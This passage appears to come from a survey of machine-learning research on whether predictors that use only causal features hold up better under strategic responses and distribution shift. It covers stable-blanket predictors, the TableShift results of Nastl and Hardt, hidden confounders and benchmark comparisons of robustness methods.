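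A predictor can incentivize improvement even if it uses no causes of the outcome. Miller and colleagues show this in the same two-feature model, using $X_2$ as the predictor. Suppose raising $X_2$ by 1 takes 0.625 units of effort on its own, but only 0.5 if the person also raises $X_1$ by 0.5. If effort is a suitable quadratic function of the changes, people choose the second option, and the average outcome rises by 0.5. In the hiring example, practising might make it easier to build an impressive portfolio.

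Miller and colleagues also prove that designing predictors to incentivize improvement is at least as hard as discovering causal structure. For example, if people can change only one feature, a predictor can lead them to improve the outcome only if that feature is a cause of it. A general method for finding such predictors, or reporting that none exists, would therefore reveal which features are causes, which often can't be determined from ordinary data on features and outcomes.

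### Two kinds of shift

Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, study how these responses affect accuracy, whether or not they improve outcomes. If a predictor uses only non-causal features, people's responses can change both the mix of features and how those features relate to the outcome. Suppose 80% of applicants at a bank's cut-off score repay their loans, compared with 50% of those just below it. If applicants from just below game the score to reach the cut-off, and they equal in number those already there, only 65% of those at the cut-off will repay.

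If the predictor uses only causes of the outcome, and these are independent of the unobserved causes, people's changes in behaviour produce a pure covariate shift. Loan applicants who reach the cut-off by changing a cause of repayment then repay at the usual rate for people at the cut-off.

Causal and non-causal features each have an advantage when people respond to the predictor. The relation between non-causal features and the outcome changes, but the new relation can be calculated from the original data if we know how people respond. The relation between causes and the outcome stays the same, but people may move to values that rarely occur in the training data, where there is too little data to estimate it.

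Horowitz and Rosenfeld designed a method that estimates, over ten rounds of deployment, how people respond and how their responses affect outcomes. They tested it on card-fraud and spam data, with simulated responses and a simulated rule for how the labels change. The table shows percent accuracy after people respond.

| Method | Card fraud | Spam |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.7 | 75.4 |
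| Repeated retraining | 75.8 | 77.2 |
| Anticipates responses but assumes outcomes stay fixed | 78.4 | 84.0 |
| Anticipates responses and changes in outcomes | 87.8 | 92.7 |

In the spam experiment, one causal feature was helpful within the range of the training data but harmful beyond it. The method that assumed fixed outcomes led people to move past that range, which turned 7.2% of cases from positive to negative. It estimated its accuracy at 91.2%, which was seven points too high.

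On the card-fraud data, the full method gained accuracy partly by inducing people to change their outcomes, and 13.8% of cases went from negative to positive. This left people worse off, with an average benefit minus costs of −0.65, compared with 0.25 under ordinary training. When Horowitz and Rosenfeld deliberately labelled causal features as non-causal and vice versa, accuracy fell gradually as the number of mistakes grew.

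### Prediction-intervention games

Their method requires knowing people's costs and observing responses over several rounds. Kühne and colleagues look for guarantees that a learner can have before deploying anything. In their prediction-intervention game, the leader uses existing data to choose a predictor $f$. The follower, who can represent a whole population, sees $f$ and responds with an intervention.

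The rules come from a causal graph which, like a selection diagram, has a node pointing to each feature that the follower may alter. The follower can replace the causal equation for each of these features with a constant, noise, or a new function that may depend on additional variables. The node does not point to $Y$, so the follower can affect the outcome only by changing its causes. For example, a driver who wants a cheaper insurance policy might buy a car with more safety features, which lowers the risk of a claim, or a car in a different colour, which does not.

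Let $V_e(f)$ be the follower's utility in environment $e$ and $R_e(f)$ the leader's risk. The leader's problem is

$$\min_f \; \sup_{e \in \mathcal{E}^*(f)} R_e(f), \qquad \mathcal{E}^*(f) = \arg\max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} V_e(f).$$

$\mathcal{E}$ contains every environment the follower could create, and $\mathcal{E}^*(f)$ contains only those the follower likes best. The supremum matters if the follower is indifferent between several of these. If $V_e(f) = R_e(f)$, this is the familiar zero-sum game.

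Solving the problem exactly is difficult and requires knowing $V_e$. Kühne and colleagues therefore study predictors based on an invariant set, a set of features whose relation to $Y$ is the same in every environment in $\mathcal{E}$. The direct causes of $Y$ form such a set. Another invariant set, the stable blanket, adds effects of $Y$ that help predict it. To find it, the leader first rules out the direct effects of $Y$ that the follower can alter, and everything downstream of them. The stable blanket consists of the direct causes of $Y$, its remaining direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects.

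In every environment, the stable-blanket predictor has the lowest risk of all predictors that don't use the features the leader ruled out. Its risk is therefore never higher than the causal predictor's in the same environment. But the follower might choose different environments for the two predictors, so comparing them in the game requires a further step.

Suppose the follower wants a high average prediction and incurs a penalty that does not depend on $f$. Both predictors give the average of $Y$ given an invariant set of features, so in each environment their average predictions equal the average of $Y$. The follower therefore has the same payoffs and best responses under either predictor, and the stable blanket has the lower or equal risk. The same conclusion holds for a follower who wants a low prediction or who wants to maximize the leader's risk.

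If the follower has a different goal, the causal predictor can have the lower error. In one example, the follower chooses between two environments and wants the average squared prediction to be small. When the leader uses the causal predictor, the follower picks an environment where the leader's error is 2/9. The stable-blanket predictor would make no errors in that environment, but the follower responds to it by picking the other one, where the error is 1/4.

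### When the stable blanket is optimal

A leader who knows nothing about the follower's goals can minimize the highest risk over all of $\mathcal{E}$. The highest risk is an upper bound on the risk in the game, whatever the follower wants. Kühne and colleagues prove that the stable-blanket predictor minimizes this bound if the follower can always make the ruled-out features useless without changing the distribution of the stable blanket. The proof resembles the earlier one for causal predictors, where the opponent replaced every non-causal feature with noise.

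The condition can fail if a ruled-out feature still carries information that the follower cannot destroy. Let $Y$ be a fair coin toss, and let the follower control $X_2$, an effect of $Y$ that is either 0 or 1. A second effect, $X_1$, always equals $Y$ when $X_2 = 0$ and differs from it 10% of the time when $X_2 = 1$. The stable blanket is empty because $X_1$ is downstream of $X_2$, so its predictor always predicts ½ and has a squared error of 0.25. A predictor that uses both features can keep its squared error to at most 0.09, whatever the follower does.

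The stable blanket may not be the best choice in the game, even when it minimizes the bound. In the worked example, the stable blanket contains only $X_1$. It minimizes the bound if $\mathcal{E}$ includes arbitrarily large shifts in $X_2$, but people with quadratic costs never choose such shifts. A learner who knows the costs can therefore reduce the error from 1 to 0.544. Kühne and colleagues leave optimal strategies against followers with limited interventions to future work.

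### Comparing predictors before deployment

With retraining, the learner sees how people respond only after deploying a predictor. In a prediction-intervention game, the leader can compare some predictors in advance, because the relation between $Y$ and an invariant set stays the same after deployment. If the leader knows the graph, data from a single environment can be enough to fit the stable-blanket predictor. The theorem guarantees that this predictor will do at least as well as the causal one against the types of follower the theorem covers.

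If the graph is unknown, the leader needs data from several environments. Kühne and colleagues suggest testing each subset of features for invariance and using the most accurate subset that passes, or averaging over several accurate ones. This offers no guarantee, since a relation that was stable in training may still change when people respond.

The averaging method was tested on a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a coloured light source and sensors along its length. The leader predicted a binary variable based on one infrared sensor. The follower chose among up to 49 interventions on two other sensors to make the average prediction as low as possible. The predictor that used every feature was the only one the follower could influence much, and it had the highest error when the follower had many options.

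A graph based on the device's documentation implied that the stable blanket was the colour setting alone. A predictor using only that setting was robust but less accurate than necessary. Statistical tests contradicted the graph, and Kühne and colleagues suspect a hidden confounder such as background light. The averaging method, which did not use the graph, also selected two sensors that the follower could not alter. It had the lowest error except when the follower had very few options.

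These results assume the leader knows the exact relation between features and outcome, but a real leader has only an estimate. In simulations, the follower moved people towards feature values where the fitted predictor was inaccurate. More training data reduced this problem for the causal and stable-blanket predictors, but not for the predictor that used every feature.

### When assumptions about people are wrong

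The optimal weight in the worked example depends on the assumed cost of shifting $X_2$. If the true cost is $a^2/(2k)$, people shift by $kw$, and the last term of the error becomes $k^2w^4$.

| Weight on $X_2$ | Cost as assumed | One third of that | One fifth of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (ordinary regression) | 0.56 | 1.06 | 2.06 |
| 0.42 (best for the assumed cost) | 0.54 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| 0.29 (best for one third of it) | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
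| 0 (causal) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The predictor designed for the assumed cost does worse than the causal one if the true cost is less than about a quarter of the assumed cost. Mistakes about people's goals can also increase the error. Suppose the learner subtracts $w^2$ because it believes that everyone wants a high prediction, but half the people want a low one. With $w = 0.5$, the error is 0.625, compared with 0.5625 without the correction.

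Classification can be far more sensitive. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, prove that for any error in the assumed relative costs of changing different features, there is a population on which a classifier that is perfect under the assumed costs does no better than chance under the true ones. This is a worst case, since the population is built around the specific error. They propose choosing a set of plausible costs and minimizing the highest risk over that set, a form of DRO whose robustness set depends on the classifier. Their training objective penalizes weight on features that people can change easily. In the table, a learner who thinks the cost could be between one third of the assumed value and the full value would choose a weight of 0.29. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) extends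 the problem to two stages, where a firm's first decisions can affect the costs that later applicants face.

People also may not optimize at all. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) point out in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that perfectly informed, rational people would move exactly to a cut-off or not move at all, leaving a gap in the distribution just below it. American credit scores from 2003 show no such gap at 620, a common cut-off for prime-rate loans. Scores on New York's high-school exit exams did jump at the pass mark, but this was because teachers adjusted them, and the jump disappeared after grading reforms.

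The theory's results also depend on the assumption that people are perfectly rational. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that stable classifiers cease to exist if even a small random share of people do not respond. When everyone is assumed to be perfectly rational, the optimal classifier also places an especially heavy burden on qualified people who want to be accepted. Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model in which each person responds to a slightly inaccurate version of the rule. The total response is then smooth, and stable classifiers exist again.

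All the guarantees for causal and stable-blanket predictors assume that people cannot change the outcome directly. *Learning in Reverse Causal Strategic Environments with Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (Somerstep, Sun and Ritov, 2024) studies a labour market where they can. Workers decide whether to acquire a skill, which raises their test scores. In a simple version of this market, employers who anticipate workers' responses earn more than employers who only react to them, and more workers become skilled. In a more detailed simulation, hiring that anticipated these responses reduced workers' total welfare.

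The prediction can also affect the outcome without any action by the person. For example, a bank that charges a higher interest rate to someone it considers risky makes that person more likely to default. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) models this as $Y = g(X) + \alpha\hat{Y}$ plus noise, where $\hat{Y}$ is the deployed prediction. Suppose a learner fits the relation between $X$ and $Y$ perfectly while the bank uses one model, and the bank then switches to another. Under squared loss, the learner's error rises by $\alpha^2$ times the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions. Using only causes of $Y$ does not help, because the relation between those causes and $Y$ has changed.

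To predict the effect of a new model, the learner has to separate the influence of $\hat{Y}$ from that of $X$. This is impossible in general if the old model was deterministic, because $X$ then determines $\hat{Y}$. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that it becomes possible under certain conditions, such as when the old predictions included randomness. The learner also needs a record of those predictions, which many datasets lack.

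## Do causal features predict better in new environments in practice?

The guarantees for causal predictors concern the worst case and assume that the target's equation never changes. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tests such predictors on ordinary data, comparing feature sets on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In all 16, the predictors that used every available feature had the highest accuracy, up to statistical error, in both the training environments and the new one.

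Each task is a yes-or-no question about a row in a table, such as whether a household receives food stamps or whether a patient will die in hospital. Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark of tables with naturally occurring shifts. In the income task, for example, the test data come from New England and the training data come from other regions of the United States. In the hospital-mortality task, the test data cover patients insured by Medicare and the training data cover patients with other kinds of insurance.

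### Sorting the features

Nobody knows the true causal graphs for these tasks. Nastl and Hardt therefore sorted the features using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner:

- Causal features almost certainly affect the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects them.
- Arguably causal features include all the causal ones, plus any that plausibly affect the target, even if the target may also affect them.
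- Anti-causal features are almost certainly effects of the target, and it is hard to argue that they affect it.
- Other features have no obvious direct causal link to the target.

In the diabetes task, models learn from white respondents to an American health survey and then predict diabetes among respondents of other races. Four of the 25 features count as causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. The arguably causal set adds 13 more, including obesity, diet, exercise and current smoking. These affect the risk of diabetes, but a diagnosis also gives people a reason to eat better or stop smoking. Six features count as anti-causal, including high blood pressure, high cholesterol, stroke and current health insurance, which people with diabetes have more reason to buy.

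The causal set is deliberately narrow and probably leaves out some real causes. The arguably causal set ideally contains every cause in the data, but may also contain effects. The table describes five of the tasks. Its last two columns give the percent accuracy of a neural network that Reddy and colleagues tuned for each task, without splitting the features by type.

| Task | What separates the environments | Features | Causal | Arguably causal | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
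|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Race | 25 | 4 | 17 | 87.7 | 83.2 |
| Food stamps | Region | 28 | 12 | 25 | 84.7 | 82.0 |
| Income | Region | 23 | 4 | 15 | 82.9 | 81.5 |
| Unemployment | Education | 26 | 11 | 21 | 97.3 | 96.0 |
| Hospital readmission | Source of admission | 46 | 5 | 42 | 65.8 | 61.8 |

### Accuracy in old and new environments

Nastl and Hardt trained 42,000 models for their main comparison. They used boosted decision trees, several kinds of neural network, robust training methods such as group DRO and, in the eight tasks with enough training environments, causal methods such as IRM. For each method and feature set, they tried 50 settings and kept the one with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. They used no data from the test environment for training or tuning. They then compared the best combinations of accuracy in the training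 and test environments that each feature set could reach.

The arguably causal features did at least as well as the causal ones on both measures in all 16 tasks. In seven tasks, models limited to the causal features did little more than predict the more common label for everyone. None of the causal training methods improved on ordinary models that used the arguably causal features.

Reddy and colleagues report the average accuracy for each feature set on some of these tasks. They averaged over five random settings instead of tuning each model.

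| Model and environment | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, training environments | 81.2 | 84.8 | 85.2 |
| Boosted trees, test environment | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network, training environments | 80.5 | 81.9 | 83.6 |
| Neural network, test environment | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |

Most of the improvement in new environments came from adding features that may well be causes. Adding the remaining features improved the boosted trees by 0.3 points and worsened the neural network by half a point. The results are therefore much stronger evidence against using only the narrow causal set than for using every feature.

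Nastl and Hardt also found that using only causal features did not generally make accuracy fall less between environments. The fall was significantly smaller with all features than with causal features in seven tasks. It was smaller with causal features only for hospital mortality, where the model predicted the more common label for everyone. The accuracy of a constant prediction changes only with the frequency of the labels, so a model can show a small fall without having learned anything. In the diabetes task, a constant prediction's accuracy differs by 4.7 points between the two groups, and the accuracy of the neural network in the first table fell by 4.4 points. The main findings also held for balanced accuracy, which gives both labels equal weight.

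### Adding effects of the target

Five tasks have anti-causal features. On their own, these features did no better than a constant prediction in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the test environment. Yet adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved accuracy in the test environment in all five tasks.

This result, which Nastl and Hardt call astounding, may arise partly because accuracy depends only on whether a predicted probability crosses one half. Suppose 10% of people have a disease, and two features each multiply the odds of it by four. The features are independent among people with the disease and among people without it. Someone with one feature has a 31% probability of having the disease, so the best guess is still "no". With both features the probability is 64%, and the best guess becomes "yes". An effect of the target can therefore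 fail to improve accuracy on its own but still improve a predictor that already uses causes.

### Causes chosen by algorithm

Nastl and Hardt also used algorithms to choose the causes. Invariant causal prediction returned any causes in only one of the six tasks where they could run it. The PC algorithm, which infers causal directions from independences among variables, returned causes in four of 14 tasks, and an extension that allows for hidden variables returned them in one.

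Some of the causes the algorithms selected were implausible. Both PC and its extension selected high blood pressure as the only cause of diabetes, although medical research indicates that diabetes raises the risk of high blood pressure. In a trial on 1,000 records, another algorithm selected being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment. Predictors that used the algorithms' selections never did better than predictors that used the arguably causal features.

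### Mistakes in the sorting

The result might depend on a few misclassified features. Nastl and Hardt tested this by removing features from the causal set and adding features to the arguably causal set, one at a time. They also tested 500 random subsets of features in each of 14 tasks. With one exception, no reduced causal set or random subset predicted significantly better in the new environment than the full set of features. The random subsets are only a small fraction of those possible, since the income task alone has about eight million.

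The exception was ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a pupil will answer a question correctly in an online learning program. Every subset of features that beat the full set left out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding, even though this is one of the clearest causes in the study. The mix of skills differs greatly between the training schools and the test schools. Leaving the skill out may have helped because the models had seen too few examples of the skills common in the test schools, a problem that the causal theorem assumes does not occur.

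In a separate test, Nastl and Hardt removed the non-causal features one at a time. Accuracy in the new environment dropped when they removed the survey year or marital status from the income task, the state of residence from the hypertension task, or the hospital from the sepsis task. They suggest that such features carry information about economic and social conditions.

### Did the theorem's assumptions hold?

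Nastl and Hardt conclude that the theory's assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind, but they do not claim to have refuted the theory. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) agree in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that the assumptions failed, but they see this as a weakness of the study, because they think it tested a choice of features that does not follow from the theory.

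Machlanski and colleagues draw their evidence from Nastl and Hardt's appendix, which reports how much each feature's relation to the target differs between the training and test environments. They examined three tasks where causal predictors were furthest behind. In the income task, the relation changed considerably for place of birth and race, which Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal. In the public health coverage task, it changed for age, cognitive difficulty and difficulty seeing. But many non-causal features had a nearly constant relation to the target. Machlanski and colleagues infer that the supposedly causal features whose relation changed were either wrongly classified or confounded by unobserved variables.

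These measurements take one feature at a time, so they could also vary between environments when the causal effects do not. Suppose that $Y \leftarrow X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon$ in every environment and both causes have variance 1. If the causes are uncorrelated, the slope of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone is 1. If their correlation is 0.8 in another environment, the slope there is 1.8. In the income task, the relation between birthplace and income could vary by region because migrants to some regions have more education, even if birthplace and education have the same effects everywhere. This would not affect a predictor that used both causes.

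But a predictor that used only $X_1$ would not be safe, and Nastl and Hardt's narrow sets probably omit causes. So the objection applies to those sets even if every feature in them is a true cause. How far it extends to the other tasks is less clear, because Machlanski and colleagues chose three with especially large differences in accuracy. They also criticize Nastl and Hardt for not checking stability before choosing features. A learner could check stability across several training environments, but not between the training data and an unseen test environment.

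### Incomplete causes and stable effects

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons why invariant predictors lose to ordinary training on realistic benchmarks. The training environments usually do not reveal which features are invariant, and the invariant features may predict the target only weakly. Their example has two causes and two effects of the target:

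$$Y \leftarrow X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X_3 \leftarrow Y + \varepsilon_3, \qquad X_4 \leftarrow Y + \varepsilon_4.$$

The causes and the noise terms all have variance 1. In the new environment, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ each receive a shift of $t$, while the equation for $X_4$ stays the same. The table gives the mean squared error of four predictors fitted to the original environment.

| Features used | $t=0$ | $t=1$ | $t=2$ | $t=3$ |
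|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cause, $X_1$ | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 11.00 |
| Both causes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both causes and the stable effect, $X_4$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All features | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |

Adding the stable effect halves the causal predictor's error at every value of $t$. Using all the features gives a lower error than using only the two causes until $t$ reaches about 2.4. The predictor that uses only one cause is worse than the all-features predictor however large the shift, because the missing cause shifts too. If Nastl and Hardt's narrow sets resemble this one-cause case, using them reduced accuracy without improving robustness.

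### A demonstration with a flipped sign

Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a case where causal features do better. They generated the target as

$$y = ax + s\,b^\top r + \varepsilon,$$

where $x$ is the causal feature, $r$ is a list of features they call non-causal, and $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance 1. They trained linear models with $s = 1$ and tested them with $s = 1$ and $s = -1$. The model with all the features did better in the first test, and the model with $x$ alone did better in the second.

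If the features are independent with variance 1 and the squares of the coefficients in $b$ add up to 1, the errors are:

| Value of $s$ in the test | Error with $x$ only | Error with all features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| −1 | 2.00 | 5.00 |

Under these conditions, using $x$ alone is better only if the coefficients of $r$ lose more than half their original size or change sign.

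But if the equation is read as causal, the features in $r$ are causes of the target, and changing $s$ changes the target's own mechanism, which the causal theorem does not allow. Only the all-features model then uses every cause, and it fails because some of its coefficients have changed sign. If $a$ had changed sign instead, the model with $x$ alone would have failed too. The simulation therefore shows that relying on an unstable coefficient is dangerous, whether or not the feature is a cause.

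A different causal model could produce the same numbers and support the intended point. Let $H$ be a hidden variable with variance 1, and let $y \leftarrow ax + H + \varepsilon$ and $r \leftarrow sH$, with a single feature $r$. When $s$ is 1 or −1, $H$ equals $sr$, so the data also satisfy $y = ax + sr + \varepsilon$. In this model $r$ does not cause $y$, and the shift flips the sign of $s$ in the equation for $r$. The theorem then applies to the shift, and the predictor that uses only $x$ is the robust one.

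### When a hidden variable shifts

Reddy and colleagues attribute the success of ordinary training with all features to hidden confounders. If $U$ is such a confounder, the relation between features and target in environment $e$ is

$$P^e(Y \mid X) = \sum_u P(Y \mid X, u)\,P^e(u \mid X).$$

The first factor is the same in every environment, but the second changes when the distribution of $U$ does. The distributions of $X$, $Y$, and $X$ given $Y$ are also averages over $U$, so a shift in one hidden variable can change all of them at once. In the food-stamp data, the regional economy might influence both a household's circumstances and whether it receives food stamps.

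This is how the pooled slope came to be reversed in their simulations, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. One set of equations they use is

$$X \leftarrow 0.3\,U + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y \leftarrow X - 2U + \varepsilon_Y,$$

where the average of $U$ is −2 in one training environment and 2 in the other. Suppose that both noise terms have variance 1, and that $U$ also has variance 1 within each environment. The slope of $Y$ on $X$ is then 0.45 in each environment but −1.07 in the pooled data, because the environment with higher values of $X$ has much lower values of $Y$.

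Suppose the average of $U$ is 4 in a new environment. The table compares five linear predictors. The fourth uses a proxy for $U$, equal to $U$ plus noise with variance 0.25.

| Predictor | Mean squared error in the new environment |
|---|---|
| $X$ with its true causal coefficient, 1 | 69.0 |
| $X$ alone, pooled regression | 37.6 |
| $X$ and the environment's average of $X$ | 4.7 |
| $X$ and a proxy for $U$ | 2.0 |
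| $X$ and $U$ itself | 1.0 |

The true causal coefficient gives the worst predictions, as in the earlier example of a shifting confounder. The average of $X$ helps because it is 0.3 times the average of $U$, and the learner can compute it without labels.

A proxy works by narrowing down the possible values of $U$ for each case. If it determined $U$ exactly, the second factor in the formula would no longer depend on the environment, and the relation between the features and the target would be stable. This may be why removing the survey year, the state or the hospital reduced accuracy in Nastl and Hardt's tests.

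A proxy for a confounder protects a predictor against shifts in the confounder, but not against changes in how the proxy relates to it. In the hidden-variable version of the sign-flip example, $r$ is a perfect proxy for $H$ during training, and a predictor that relies on $r$ fails when that relation reverses. Whether a non-causal feature helps therefore depends on whether the confounder or the feature's relation to it is more likely to change.

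### A decomposition of predictive information

Reddy and colleagues support their account with information theory. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the average number of bits that knowing $A$ reveals about $B$, and $I(A;B\mid C)$ is the same quantity when $C$ is already known. Let $\phi$ be the features a model has learned, $\hat Y$ its prediction and $E$ the environment. The information in the prediction is then

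$$I(Y;\hat Y) = I(\phi;Y\mid E) + \tfrac12\big[I(Y;E) - I(Y;E\mid\phi)\big] + \tfrac12\big[I(\phi;E) - I(\phi;E\mid Y)\big] - I(\phi;Y\mid\hat Y).$$

The first term is the information that the features carry about the target within environments. The last term is the information in the features that the prediction does not use. The first bracket is the change in the target's frequency between environments minus the change in its relation to the features. The second bracket is the corresponding difference for the features. The formula follows from expanding $I(\phi;Y)$ in two ways and averaging the results.

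They then argue that both brackets vanish under hidden confounding if the features are all causes or all effects of the target. They conclude that a learner should fit a separate relation for each environment instead of a single invariant one. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues present the same result as a theorem in *When Shifts Happen*, their slides for the ICLR 2026 conference.

The proof does not work in general. Both brackets equal $I(\phi;Y) - I(\phi;Y\mid E)$. For features that cause the target, the proof assumes that the first bracket is never negative and the second is never positive. Both assumptions can hold only if this shared value is zero, and often it is not. Suppose $U$ is always 0 in one environment and always 1 in another, equally common one. Let $X$ copy $U$, and let $Y$ be 1 only if $X$ and $U$ are both 1. Then $X$ predicts $Y$ perfectly and carries one bit of information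 about it. Within each environment nothing varies, so the first term is zero, and the simplified formula gives zero bits instead of one.

In the same work, Reddy and colleagues try to prove that proxies make the relation between features and target more stable. One step assumes that conditioning on the environment reduces mutual information, which they say is only usually true, so the general theorem is not established. The argument for proxies is sound when they reveal the confounder and their relation to it is fixed, as in the numerical example.

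### Evidence for hidden confounders in real data

On eight of the TableShift tasks, Reddy and colleagues estimated how much the features, the target and the relations between them differ across environments. Every measure was significantly above zero, which they take as a sign of hidden confounding. But all the measures can be positive without any hidden confounder, for example if a state rewrites its eligibility rules for food stamps and its population also changes.

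The estimates are also unreliable. For seven of the eight tasks, the reported change in the relation between features and target is between 1.9 and 2.1 bits, which is impossible because a yes-or-no target contains at most one bit of information.

Reddy and colleagues also report that the measures tend to move in the favourable direction as features are added and accuracy improves. For boosted trees, the information within environments did so in 89% of comparisons. However, the formal definition of this score counts how often a measure moves in the favourable direction when features are added, whether or not accuracy improves. Adding features can never reduce the information available within environments, so a high score is weak evidence that this information improves predictions in new environments.

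Their simulations are more persuasive. The error in new environments fell when they added proxies for a hidden confounder, using up to 20. For the real tasks, they asked the language model GPT-4o to list possible confounders, and its list included local economic conditions and public assistance policies. These are plausible, but nobody has measured them in these data or shown that they explain the differences in accuracy.

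### Should a predictor use only causes?

These results don't contradict the theorem on worst-case optimality. The theorem is about the highest error over a whole set of environments, while each of the 16 tasks has one fixed test set. A causal predictor could do worse than another predictor in every environment observed so far and still have the lowest worst-case error. The theorem's assumptions probably didn't hold either, since the narrow feature sets omit causes and the target's mechanism may differ between places. For example, Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but had much less effect in California.

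The benchmarks measure how well predictors perform in another region, institution or population group. In the five tasks in the first table, the neural network did between one and four percentage points worse after the move, which suggests that many useful relations stayed fairly stable. Nastl and Hardt say that the best classifier is the same everywhere if the environments are reweightings of one another, which is true if the weights depend only on the features. If the weights also depend on the target, the best classifier can change, as it does for pneumonia when the disease becomes more common in winter.

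These tasks provide little evidence about cases where someone deliberately manipulates a feature or where a policy suddenly changes what the feature means. Nastl and Hardt suggest two medical examples where causal reasoning may help. One is the pneumonia model that learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk. In the other, models trained on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 became much less accurate after the hospital changed its information system in 2008, but models that grouped the raw measurements into clinical concepts lost surprisingly little accuracy.

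These results don't support the advice to use only well-established causes for ordinary tables of personal data. Leaving out plausible causes made predictions worse, and many non-causal features improved them. It makes more sense to start with all the features and remove one when there is a specific reason to expect its relation to the target to change. The averages for boosted trees suggest that removing doubtful non-causal features may make predictions only slightly worse, as long as the plausible causes remain.

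A few labelled examples from the new environment can help to choose between feature sets. Kostin and colleagues train one predictor on each candidate set, using the original data, and then use the new examples to discard the candidates that do badly. The number of new examples they need is inversely proportional to the difference in risk between good and bad candidates, so larger shifts require fewer. In simulations of their four-feature example with a medium-sized shift, four new examples were too few to reject the unstable candidates, but eight reduced the error markedly. They also tried the method on gene-expression data, where invariant causal prediction accepted no feature sets, so they had to start from all 512 possible subsets.

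## How do practical robustness methods compare?

Developers can also keep all the features and change the training algorithm. In 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared many such algorithms in DomainBed, a suite of seven image datasets, each split into environments such as photographs and sketches. With equal tuning, no algorithm beat ERM by more than one percentage point on average. TableShift, the 2023 benchmark that supplied most of Nastl and Hardt's tasks, produced similar results on tabular data. Robustness methods narrowed the accuracy gap between old and new environments, but they also lowered accuracy in the old ones.

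Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 mostly show the same result for older methods such as IRM and group DRO. A clear exception occurs when the training data link a recognizable source to the label and that link later reverses. ERM then fails badly, and rebalancing the data helps more than elaborate robustness methods.

### What each method needs

All these methods need labelled training data. The table lists what else they need.

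| Method | What it changes | Extra information |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | Nothing | None |
| IRM and risk extrapolation | Penalize differences between environments | Environment labels |
| Group DRO | Minimizes the highest risk in any group | Group labels |
| Feature alignment (CORAL, DANN) | Makes the network's internal features look alike in all environments | Environment labels, or unlabelled test data |
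| Data augmentation (Mixup) | Adds altered or blended training examples | None for Mixup |
| Reweighting and resampling | Make chosen groups equally common in training | Group labels |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | Keeps the learned features and refits the final layer on balanced data | Group labels for the balanced data |
| Large-scale pretraining | Starts from a network trained on a large general dataset | The pretrained network |

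CORAL matches the covariances of the features across environments. DANN trains a second network to predict the environment from the features, and adjusts the features until the predictions fail.

### Near ties on image benchmarks

Two papers from 2026 report scores for old and new methods on three DomainBed datasets (PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome). Behnam and Wang kept a small pretrained network fixed and trained a few layers on top of it. In *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, Yeom, Chae and colleagues further trained a larger pretrained network. The table shows percent accuracy in held-out environments, averaged over the three datasets.

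| Method | Small fixed network | Larger trained network |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.3 | 76.5 |
| IRM | 64.3 | 75.4 |
| Risk extrapolation | 63.8 | 76.5 |
| Group DRO | – | 75.7 |
| Mixup | – | 76.7 |
| CORAL | – | 77.9 |
| SWAD, which averages the network's parameters during training | – | 79.3 |
| The paper's own method | 67.5 | 79.8 |

ERM, IRM and risk extrapolation are within about one point of each other in each column, but the two columns differ by 11 to 13 points. So the network and how much of it the researchers trained mattered far more than the choice among these three methods.

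The lead of the new methods is harder to judge, because Behnam and Wang averaged these scores over five runs but give no error bars. Their advantage disappeared when they trained the whole network on PACS and tested it on photographs. Averaged over three runs, their method scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. Photographs resemble the images used for pretraining, so there was little room for improvement. With the fixed network, ERM had an accuracy of 93.2% on photographs but only 37.6% on sketches. An environment held out of training can therefore still resemble the pretraining data.

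Yeom and colleagues also give no error bars for these scores. Their scores for ERM, IRM, risk extrapolation, group DRO, Mixup and CORAL exactly match DomainBed's published results from 2020, so they probably did not rerun these older methods.

They do report the spread between runs on five other benchmarks, in which some classes are rare and class frequencies differ between environments. Their method beat ERM on all five by 1.3 to 8.6 points, with a spread of at most 0.4 points for either method. Here too, the scores for older methods come from an earlier paper. Average accuracy over the five benchmarks was 77.6% for ERM, 76.8% for IRM and 75.9% for group DRO. A method that retrains only the last layer, with all classes equally common, reached 79.2%. Most of its advantage over ERM came from the camera-trap data, where it scored 81.6 ± 0.1%, compared with 75.3 ± 0.3% for ERM.

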